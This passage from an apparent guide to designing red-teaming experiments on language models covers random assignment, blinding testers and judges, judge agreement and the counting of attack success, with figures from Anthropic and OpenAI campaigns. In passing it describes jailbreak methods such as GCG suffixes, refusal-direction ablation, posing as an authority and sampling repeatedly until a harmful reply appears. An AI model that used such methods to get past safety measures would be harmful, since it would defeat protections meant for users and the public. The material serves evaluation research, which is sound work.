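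The schedule should be secret as well as random, so that people cannot influence who gets which target. An organiser who knows that the next slot is on the company's new model might, without meaning any harm, hold back the strongest tester until the following one. A tester who knows it might save a promising attack. Alternating between targets, or assigning them by date of birth, does not count as random because people can predict what comes next. Ideally, someone outside the campaign generates the schedule by computer, and the testing software reveals each assignment only when the session starts. Preventing testers from recognising the target once they start requires a separate measure, blinding.

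The organiser should also write down the analysis plan before the first attack, including the main comparison, the unit, the statistical model, how to treat testers who leave early and when to stop. Five targets make ten possible pairs. If all five were equally robust, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would give about a 29% chance of finding at least one false difference.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. According to the CONSORT guide, testing the data five times during a trial at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Red-teaming organisers often see successes come in daily, so they can easily stop when the gap between conditions looks convincing. Stopping early also leaves a Williams design unfinished, so the testing orders are no longer balanced.

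Plans can change for good reasons, such as a target going offline, as long as the published account gives the change and its date. Medical researchers have often failed to report such changes. One comparison of 102 trials with their original plans found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome.

If testers tend to quit after a frustrating session on a robust target, those who remain for later sessions will be unusually persistent. Publishing the number who left, for each testing order and session, lets readers see whether this happened.

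### Anthropic's 2022 experiment

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes an early, large example of random assignment in red-teaming. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they faced. The paper does not specify whether the researchers made a new random draw for each worker, task or conversation.

There were four types of model, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt containing 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third used rejection sampling, in which the model produced 16 replies and the worker saw the two least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewarding it for replies that people would prefer. A separate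 "preference model", trained on people's choices between replies, ranked the 16 replies and supplied the rewards.

The best-known finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. But the RLHF trend appeared only when the researchers measured harm with the preference model. The workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend for any type. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well with a preference model, so the trend may partly reflect larger models getting better at this. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack overall, apparently because it tended to give evasive answers.

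Random assignment could not make the attacks on different models fully comparable, because the models did not all exist from the start. Anthropic built the rejection sampling and RLHF models using data from attacks on the prompted model, so some of those attacks must have come first. If workers improved over the eight months, the newer models faced more practised attackers and may have been more robust than they looked. The researchers' statistical check adjusted for each worker's overall ability, but not for the date or how much experience the worker had at the time. The attacks were also unevenly distributed. The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, 46% of the total, because the researchers needed the data for training, while each of the other eleven received between about 1,150 and 3,100.

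Random assignment did not make judgements of success more consistent. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the five-point scale that the original worker had used. Agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker who had made the attack.

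Later evidence suggests that more capable models are not reliably harder to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found no strong correlation between a model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and how often attacks found on other models succeeded against it. The comparison covered models from several developers, whose safety training differs, so it does not directly contradict a trend within one family of models.

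Automation has also made some problems in this kind of experiment easier to solve. In their simulations, Feffer and colleagues could keep the attacker identical from one test to the next, which is impossible with people. An experimenter can also start every attack with a fresh copy of the attacking model, which has no memory of earlier targets and so provides the complete washout that human testers can't have.

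### When attacks spread between testers

Random assignment balances what testers know when they start, but not what they later learn from each other. Suppose 40 testers attack two models, and 5% of attempts succeed on each model. Halfway through, one tester finds a trick that raises the success rate on model A to 15% but does nothing on model B, and everyone hears about it. Over the whole campaign, A's rate will be about 10% and B's will be 5%.

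The difference is real, but it comes from a single discovery. Nearly all the testers will have done better on A, so an ordinary analysis will treat their results as about 40 separate pieces of evidence and give a narrow interval. If the organiser repeated the campaign and nobody found the trick, the two models would look the same. The randomisation calculation with six testers also fails here, because it assumes that one tester's score does not depend on what the others were doing.

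It is hard to tell how much attacks spread in practice. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, nine people contributed to one of the five groups of nearly identical attacks. They may have copied each other or, as the researchers point out, started from the same well-known techniques. Either way, their successes were not nine independent discoveries. A shared template can also matter a great deal, because adapting one takes little effort. The earlier agent competition produced groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked on at least five kinds of forbidden behaviour and at least two models.

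Asking testers not to share their methods helps, but colleagues still talk to each other, and organisers cannot stop outsiders from publishing jailbreaks. In a Latin square, every target is attacked in every session, so new knowledge at least reaches the attackers of all targets at the same time. If model A is tested in March and model B in April, model B's attackers can use knowledge that model A's attackers lacked, even if the organiser carefully randomises the testers within each month.

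A stronger solution is to divide the team into groups that have no contact with each other and randomise the order of targets by group. Medical researchers call this a cluster crossover trial. Randomising groups instead of individuals normally reduces precision considerably, but *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) notes that having each group receive every treatment can largely make up for the loss. The 40 testers could form eight groups of five, with free sharing inside each group. If the two models were equally robust, the chance that all eight groups would independently find the same one weaker is less than 1%, so such a result would be convincing.

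Organisers who can't separate their testers can still count how many distinct attacks the testers found. In the agent competition, researchers used software to convert each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. An analyst could do the same with the 20 successes found at each compute level in a campaign like the one on o1-preview. If 15 of them were versions of one template, the result for that level would depend heavily on whoever thought of the template.

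## Blinding testers and judges

A secret schedule keeps testers from knowing which target comes next, but once a session starts they may recognise the target from its replies. Blinding therefore has to hide the target's identity throughout the session, from judges and analysts as well as testers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Organisers have to address such bias before the campaign starts because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical technique reliably corrects for it afterwards.

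### Three kinds of blind

Testers, judges and analysts can each bias a comparison, so each group needs its own blind.

| Blind | What to hide | Bias it guards against | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | The target's name, compute level and safeguards, and the result the organiser expects | Trying harder on one target, or choosing different attacks for it | One interface for all targets, with code names and equal delays |
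| Judge | The same, plus the tester's own opinion of the attack and other judges' scores | Leniency towards one target when a reply is borderline | One shuffled queue of replies from all targets, without names |
| Analyst | Which code name belongs to which target | Exclusions or statistical choices that favour one result | An outsider who keeps the key until the analysis is final |

An organiser may hide some facts about a campaign and reveal others, but can easily forget to hide the expected result. Testers who know that the company hopes to show a benefit from extra reasoning may start looking for signs of it. The organiser need only tell them that the campaign compares several targets. The phrase "double-blind" doesn't specify which groups were unaware of what, so a published account should list what was hidden from each group.

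Public comparison sites have worked out many of the practical details of blinding. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, labels the two outputs "Video A" and "Video B" and randomises their sides for every pair. If one model always appeared on the left, a rater who recognised it once could identify it for the rest of the session. Red-teamers need to learn how a target behaves, so each target should probably keep the same code name for a whole session and then get a new one.

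*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* is a good example of how to blind judges. Its human raters did not know which language model had helped produce a piece of work, how the researchers had described that model to the user, or what score an AI judge had given. Judges in a red-teaming campaign usually need to read the whole conversation, so someone also has to remove model names from the testers' prompts.

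AI judges need blinding too. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked AI models to choose between literary passages written by humans and by AI. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.7% of the time. That share fell to 39.6% when neutral labels correctly identified the authors and rose to 62.7% when the labels were swapped. But hiding names may not be enough. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each mildly favoured their own answers even without labels. A judge from a developer with no model in the comparison would avoid this conflict.

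Blinding analysts matters most for decisions that the written plan does not cover, such as whether to drop a tester who misunderstood the instructions. The analyst makes these decisions on data labelled "P" and "Q", and only then learns which target is which. The blind is weaker if the data include reply lengths or costs, because these could reveal which label belongs to the model that reasons for longer.

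### How a blind breaks

**Response time.** A model that reasons for longer usually takes longer to reply. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site for comparing models' code, shows both answers only when both are complete, so that speed does not influence the vote. If testers see one target at a time, the interface can hold every reply until a fixed time has passed, then show it all at once. With one reply per attempt and a one-minute wait, a campaign of 1,640 attempts would involve only about 27 hours of waiting, or 41 minutes for each of 40 testers. Long conversations would multiply the waiting time. Adding random delays is less effective because the slower target would still be slower on average.

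The amount of reasoning shown on screen reveals the target's compute level. Hiding the reasoning for every target preserves the blinding, but the campaign will then miss harmful instructions that appear only there. If the product will show reasoning to users, the organiser can save the hidden text and have separate judges assess it later.

**House style.** Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models. It identified the source of new replies 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test of four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to use plain text. It stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the replies. In a red-teaming campaign, rewriting would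 also risk removing the detail that makes a reply dangerous.

Related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a reply 59.8% of the time, and it did little better than chance at distinguishing replies that one model had generated with different sampling methods. Blinding should therefore work better between versions of one model than between models from different developers, though Sun and colleagues did not test different compute levels. People don't have a classifier's training, but an expert who has spent months attacking a popular model may know its habits well.

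Testers can break the blinding by asking the model who it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 unreleased models from 10 companies this way on Chatbot Arena and failed with only 14. Chatbot Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. This is a poor rule for red-teaming, because questions about identity may be part of a genuine attack, and one target may reveal its name more often than another. It would be better to keep these conversations in the main analysis and publish a second analysis without them. An organiser could instead add a hidden instruction not to reveal the name, but this changes the target's configuration and possibly its robustness.

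Testers can identify a model even when it doesn't state its name. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Forty answers were enough to identify the model 92.5% of the time. A general instruction to be a helpful or friendly assistant lowered accuracy by only 6 to 16 percentage points. Testers can also notice some differences without any software. When Parikh asked for the date, GPT-5.5 gave it correctly and GPT-5.6 could not. In a measurement campaign, the organiser can forbid such questions and check the logs for them.

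Parikh's method can also protect a campaign from testing the wrong model. In a check of 96 hosted versions of 13 open models, 92 matched the advertised model, but one sold as Llama 4 Maverick was Gemma 4. Blinded testers are unlikely to notice such a substitution or a mix-up of code names, so someone who is not testing or judging should confirm the identity of every target before the campaign and again while it is running.

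### Checking whether the blind held

The usual check is to ask testers and judges to guess the condition, state how confident they are and give a reason. Suppose there are two targets, and everyone who does not recognise them guesses at random. Then

share who recognise the targets = 2 × share of correct guesses − 1

If 65% guess correctly, about 30% recognised the targets and the rest were split evenly.

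Passing this check gives little reassurance when the team is small. With 25 testers, at least 18 would have to guess correctly for the result to be statistically significant (on a one-sided test at the 5% level). If 30% of testers could recognise the targets, a team of this size would reach 18 only about three times in ten. Judges can make a guess for each of several hundred replies, which gives more data, although guesses by the same person are not independent.

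Correct guesses are also hard to interpret. A tester who breaks target P in five minutes may guess that it is the older model, and may be right because the older model is weaker. In that case, the guess was based on the result of the attack, and the blinding may have worked until then. The CONSORT guidelines once included an item on reporting how well blinding had worked, but later versions dropped it, partly because of doubts about what such guesses mean.

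It helps to ask testers early which target they think they have, because a guess made after the first few messages, before any attack has succeeded, depends less on the target's robustness than a guess made at the end. It also helps to ask for their reasons, since several testers saying that one target was slower points to a leak the organiser can fix, whereas if they say it was harder to break, there may be no leak.

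Wrong guesses also matter, because a tester who is confident in one may still change tactics. The analyst can compare testers who believed P was the new model with those who believed it was the old one. If the first group gave up on P sooner, their expectations probably influenced the campaign.

### The comparison of GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI's campaign on violent attack planning is one of the few expert campaigns with a published result from a blinded comparison. In it, 25 security professionals compared GPT-5 with o3. OpenAI encouraged the testers to use their own judgement in looking for information that could help someone plan an attack. They asked about the security of sensitive sites and people, about making and using deadly weapons, and about other information a motivated attacker might collect. They often posed as an authority figure or claimed a legitimate safety need.

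For each conversation, the interface produced replies from gpt-5-thinking and o3 in parallel, with both models anonymised. OpenAI chose o3 as the baseline because it considered o3 the safest of its earlier reasoning models. The testers compared the replies throughout the conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end. OpenAI normalised the ratings by conversation and user but did not explain exactly how.

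Testers rated gpt-5-thinking as safer in 65.1% of comparisons (95% interval: 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI reported an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.61, which it described as large. It attributed the result to how much detail the models gave and to GPT-5's training in "safe completions", which teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy, for example by answering a risky question in general terms. OpenAI had trained o3 mainly to refuse such questions.

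If every message went to both models, as the description suggests, the parallel design prevented testers from trying more attacks on one model than on the other. But the attacks may still have suited one model better. For example, if o3 mentions a useful detail, the tester may ask a follow-up question about it. That question may make little sense in the conversation with gpt-5-thinking, which never mentioned the detail, and its reply may look safer as a result.

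The figures in the next four paragraphs, apart from the published results, are additional calculations. Cohen's h compares two proportions after a transformation:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Comparing 65.1% with 34.9% gives an h of 0.61. But these two percentages are the same result, since one model wins whenever the other loses. If the testers had seen no difference, each model would have won half the time, and comparing 65.1% with 50% gives an h of about 0.31. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.31 is between small and medium, and even 0.61 is closer to medium than to large.

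The interval is also surprisingly narrow. If every rating were independent, an interval of ±1.4 points would require about 4,450 ratings, or nearly 180 per tester. But if ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 10 and the interval would run from roughly 61% to 70%. The interval would include 50% only if the correlation were about 0.65 or higher. The direction of the result is fairly secure for testers like these, but its size is much less certain than the published interval implies.

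Testers could have recognised a model by its style, which would have weakened the blinding. The public had been using o3 for months, and a tester who knew it well might have noticed that one model refused while the other gave cautious general answers. An interface can't hide this difference, because it is part of what the testers were rating. OpenAI does not report asking them to guess which model was which. Recognition alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because testers would have had to recognise gpt-5-thinking and automatically prefer it in about 30% of comparisons, while splitting evenly in the others. If they did so in 10% of comparisons, they would still have preferred it in about 61% of the rest.

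"Safer" is also a relative judgement, so the same win rate could come from two very safe models or two dangerous ones. A tester might choose between two harmless replies, or between one that gives an attacker nine of ten necessary steps and one that gives all ten. In an automated test with known jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output on 99.9% of violence prompts and o3 on 99.2%. If the experts' attacks failed almost as often, many of their choices were between two acceptable answers. The two models' win rates add up to 100%, so OpenAI must have excluded ties, split them or not allowed them. If the models were equally safe in half the comparisons, and testers chose at random in those, gpt-5-thinking won about 80% of the rest.

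The testers assessed how well their jailbreaks worked and how useful the information was, but OpenAI did not publish those results, which would be a better guide to the remaining danger than the win rate. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 specialists also judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 on content safety and the most severe harms. This supports the direction of the result, although OpenAI does not say whether Microsoft's comparison was blinded.

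### What medical trials show about blinding

Medicine has much more evidence on how far blinding changes results. The most convincing studies compare blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials that allowed this comparison, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

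Unblinded assessors made treatments look better, exaggerating the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure with and without the new treatment, by 36% on average (95% interval 4% to 57%). They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who received the new treatment, but only 18% fewer in the control groups. The effect varied widely, and in some trials it went the other way. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports this result alongside two others on subjective outcomes. Unblinded assessment exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations on measurement scales, and hazard ratios by 27% when the outcome was the time until an event.

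Only a few errors produced this bias, since reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed it. A few errors could easily bias red-teaming results too. Suppose a judge reads 200 replies from an old model and 200 from a new one, and 20 from each are harmful. If the judge marks six of the new model's harmful replies as harmless, the measured attack success rate against the new model falls from 10% to 7%, and the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0.68. The judge would still be right about 98.5% of the replies, so a high rate of agreement between judges would not rule out a serious bias.

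The largest study of the subject, however, found no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reports this study, known as MetaBLIND, which used 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of the unblinded to the blinded odds ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. For patients who reported their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, so even a large bias was possible.

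An exaggeration of between 4% and 14% by unblinded assessors would fit both intervals, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. MetaBLIND also compared different trials, which may have differed in more than blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials in ordinary clinical conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which could hide an exaggeration. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients largely avoids this problem, but trials that include both are rare and may not be typical. The MetaBLIND results surprised the researchers, who recommended that trials continue to use blinding where feasible.

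Red-teaming measures harm, and there is some separate evidence on how blinding affects measurements of harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that odds ratios for side effects were about 32% lower in trials that did not blind participants. This result also comes from comparing different trials, so it has the same weakness as MetaBLIND.

The medical evidence is a good reason to blind judges, whose decisions about borderline replies resemble a doctor's assessment of a wound. It is a less reliable guide to blinding testers. MetaBLIND found no effect from blinding doctors and nurses, but expectations could matter more in red-teaming. A patient may recover whatever the staff expect, but a tester has to keep trying until a jailbreak works.

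Organisers could measure the judges' bias directly by using the design that Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for. Two randomly chosen panels would score the same few hundred replies, but only one panel would see the model names. This would show whether the names change how the targets compare, and it requires no new attacks.

### When testers should know the target

Blinding testers to which model they are attacking takes away knowledge that real attackers have. Someone who wants dangerous help from a chatbot knows which one they are using, so they can read its documentation, look up recent jailbreaks for it and learn how its filters respond. A tester who sees only a code name must spend time finding these things out or rely on general tricks, so a blinded campaign may make every target look more robust than it is.

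Blinding testers can also hide differences between targets. Suppose model A has a serious weakness that anyone could infer from its documentation, and model B does not. Informed testers would go straight to the weakness, but blinded testers might never find it, and the two models would then look equally safe.

Blinded and open campaigns measure different things. A blinded campaign estimates how much harder one target is to attack than another when testers bring the same knowledge and expectations to both. Developers need this to learn whether a change, such as more reasoning, has made a model harder to attack. An open campaign estimates how well a target withstands people who know what it is. Medical researchers have a similar debate about blinded trials under controlled conditions versus unblinded trials that resemble ordinary care.

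In an open comparison, a new model may look more robust than it will after a few months of public use, because attackers have had months to learn about the old model and almost no time with its successor. Blinding does not completely remove the new model's advantage, since testers' familiar tricks may still suit the old model better.

The organiser can give blinded testers some of the knowledge they lack, without revealing names, by providing a fact sheet on each target's safeguards, reasoning settings and known weaknesses. Alternatively, the organiser can begin with a blinded phase, then reveal the names to a randomly chosen half of the testers and give everyone the same additional time. Both halves will have had practice, so a difference between them in the second phase would show how much knowing the target helps.

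An open campaign is better when the goal is discovery, because testers should use every clue they have. It is also better for testing a finished product. The groups that attacked ChatGPT's connections to email and other services had to work inside ChatGPT, so hiding the product would have made little sense. A developer who wants to claim that even a well-informed attacker would fail needs testers who are well informed, as the UK AI Security Institute was when it tested GPT-5.

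If most testers can identify a model from its first reply, calling the campaign blinded gives readers false confidence. It would be more honest to tell testers which models they are testing, set the same minimum effort for each and record how long testers spend on it.

Judges can be blinded even when testers know the target. Surgical trials have the same problem, since surgeons usually know which operation they are performing. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that 81% of placebo-controlled surgical trials nevertheless blinded both patients and assessors. Some also blinded the surgeon. For example, in trials of a palate implant, the manufacturer prepared the insertion device with or without the implant inside. However, *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that medical researchers often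 don't blind assessors in otherwise open trials, even when they could.

Judges are easier to blind than testers, because the organiser can save the replies, remove the model names and shuffle the replies before anyone scores them. The main difficulty is that a prompt written for a particular model may reveal which model replied. Replaying each prompt on every target model would help, since judges would then see replies from all of them to the same prompt.

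## Judging success and measuring attacker effort

A judge who doesn't know which model wrote a reply still has to decide whether the attack worked. An analyst then summarizes hundreds of these verdicts as a success rate, an average number of attempts or a number of expert hours. Both people's choices can change the result even when the target model stays the same.

### What counts as success

Suppose a tester asks a model for a message that would trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. The model's reply would score differently under three possible rules.

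| Reply | Anything except a refusal counts | The model must do what the tester asked | The reply must be able to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | No | No |
| General account of how such scams work | Yes | No | No |
| Obviously joking message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft without the persuasive part | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Finished, convincing message | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, distinguish replies that follow the instruction from replies that could cause harm. Their guideline weighs the two criteria differently by topic. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gives steps counts as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, a reply counts only if it could plausibly cause harm, which excludes obvious jokes.

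Partial help is easier to judge against a reference point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes jailbreaks whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related two-step test of severity, in which OpenAI first checks how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, then how much it degrades the model's abilities. For example, a jailbreak that makes the model answer in a strange code might unlock every topic but leave the answers too garbled to use.

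For replies that give general information, the written criteria could include whether an ordinary textbook gives the same content in the same detail. They should also specify which part of a conversation the judge scores. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final reply, while its tests using long simulated conversations about mental health score every reply. If a model gives dangerous advice in its fifth reply and corrects itself in its sixth and last, only the second method records a failure.

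Even with good criteria, a judge may not know enough to apply them. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could tell whether a piece of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history as plausible.

### How far expert judges agree

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores from AI graders, and a companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives clinicians' ratings. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving severe mental health symptoms, self-harm or emotional reliance on AI. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, a level OpenAI calls fair.

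It is hard to interpret these percentages without knowing how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic for two judges, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI published neither kappa nor the share of replies the clinicians considered undesirable. If they considered half the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor.

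Disagreement of this size can hide real differences between targets. Suppose there is a correct verdict for every reply, and the clinicians' mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. Agreement of 71% to 77% would then mean that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time. The effect on a success rate follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give:

expected measured rate = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true success rate))

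The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%. If attacks truly succeed 10% of the time on one model and 5% on another, the expected measured rates are 22% and 18.5%. The first model is twice as vulnerable as the second but looks only about a fifth more vulnerable.

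A majority vote of three such judges would be right about 94% of the time and give rates of about 15% and 11%. These rates are closer to the truth but still far from it, because most replies are harmless and even a small share of false alarms can outnumber the real successes. An analyst can also estimate the true rate by reversing the formula, using a sample of replies that experts have checked carefully. Each target needs its own sample. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two automated judges often scored a distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

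When two judges disagree, a third with relevant expertise can decide. The organiser should keep the original scores, because agreement measured after a discussion will be misleadingly high. If a dispute exposes a gap in the criteria, the organiser can fill it and rescore the affected replies from every target. When experts disagree because they hold different views of good practice, a vote won't settle who is right, so the organiser can publish one success rate under a strict reading of the criteria and another under a lenient one.

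The clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health symptoms. OpenAI also used AI graders to compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, and measured a much larger improvement. Acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%, which means unacceptable ones fell by about 90%. The different baselines may explain much of the gap. But OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the graders may also have given higher scores to the behaviour that training targeted.

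### Eight evaluators and the same replies

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, found by searching major research venues in June 2025. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the scoring model, and 23 gave none (some papers used more than one approach). In most of the papers, therefore, an existing dataset, classifier or judge prompt determined what counted as success.

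To find out how much this matters, they collected replies to 520 harmful requests from two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used two attacks. GCG adds a computer-generated string of text to the request, while refusal-direction ablation edits the model's internals to suppress refusals. Eight automated evaluators each scored all 2,080 replies. One searched for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four used GPT-4o with different judge prompts. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand.

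GCG's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. All eight evaluators classified 918 of the replies as failures and 10 as successes, so they disagreed about only 112. Easy refusals made overall agreement high, but the 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had labelled as successes.

OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other replies, yet it agreed with the annotator on 92% of replies. A judge that called everything harmless would have agreed on 95%. The tool's kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.81 for the best evaluator, a GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and required a yes-or-no answer.

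| Scorer | GCG success on Llama-2 | GCG success on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The annotator found little difference between the models, and six of the eight evaluators scored them within a percentage point of each other. Of the other two, the HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust because it missed 16 of the 26 successes on that model, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool made Llama-3 look weaker because it flagged 34 harmless replies, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scored each reply without the request and treated a mention of bombs as harmful even in a refusal.

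Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03), and it came largely from those refusals. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, but it may still come from the judge.

The cutoff on a scale can matter as much as the choice of evaluator. One evaluator used GPT-4o, prompted to score harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. An organiser who set the cutoff after seeing the scores could choose the one that gave the rate they wanted to report.

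Large differences were much more stable across evaluators. Under every evaluator, the success rate of refusal-direction ablation was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than that of GCG. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to change the conclusion when targets have similar attack success rates, as successive versions of a model often do.

The experiment used English requests from a single dataset, two small models and one annotator, who wrote the guideline after a pilot round. The four GPT-4o prompts differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The review covered only papers that describe their work as red-teaming and may have missed industry reports. Even so, two evaluators from published research ranked two models in opposite orders on identical replies. Wan and colleagues recommend testing important comparisons with more than one evaluator, which takes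 little extra work once the organiser has saved the replies.

### What a success rate estimates

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not be comparable, because they may estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that three things define the quantity a success rate is meant to estimate (the estimand): the criteria for success, the range of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts and the attacker's access. Two rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable and each rate validly measures its own estimand.

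On this test, two figures from OpenAI's campaigns are not comparable. About 4.4% of attempts succeeded against o1-preview at its highest compute level, while 0.98% succeeded against GPT-5 on Gray Swan's platform. The first figure covers four harm categories and the second covers only biological weapons, and the campaigns used different testers and different definitions of success. GPT-5 may well be more robust, but these two figures can't establish that.

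The requests also have to represent the goals the organiser cares about. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had succeeded more than 80% of the time, apparently despite OpenAI's rules. But only one of the ten prompts in that category clearly asked for something the rules prohibited. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so the high success rate resulted mostly from the choice of prompts.

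OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous model. After investigating, OpenAI attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, a task its policies allow. It published the original score with a note. Checking only disappointing scores would introduce a bias, because errors that make a model look safer would remain.

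Giving every model identical prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In a test of known jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra gave safe replies to 97.3% of high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.8%. OpenAI had generated the prompts with automated attackers instructed to break its earlier models, so it noted that low scores for those models were expected. As with regression testing, Astra's high score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks designed for it. OpenAI's multi-turn test is better suited to measuring that, because its attackers adapt to each model's answers.

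### How extra attempts change the rate

If each attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

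The last column comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their Generation Exploitation method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method produced 392 replies to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one reply per request. With 392 attempts, even an attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would almost always succeed at least once.

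Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well a model resists repeated requests. They sent Llama 2 the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a high "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should have to beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

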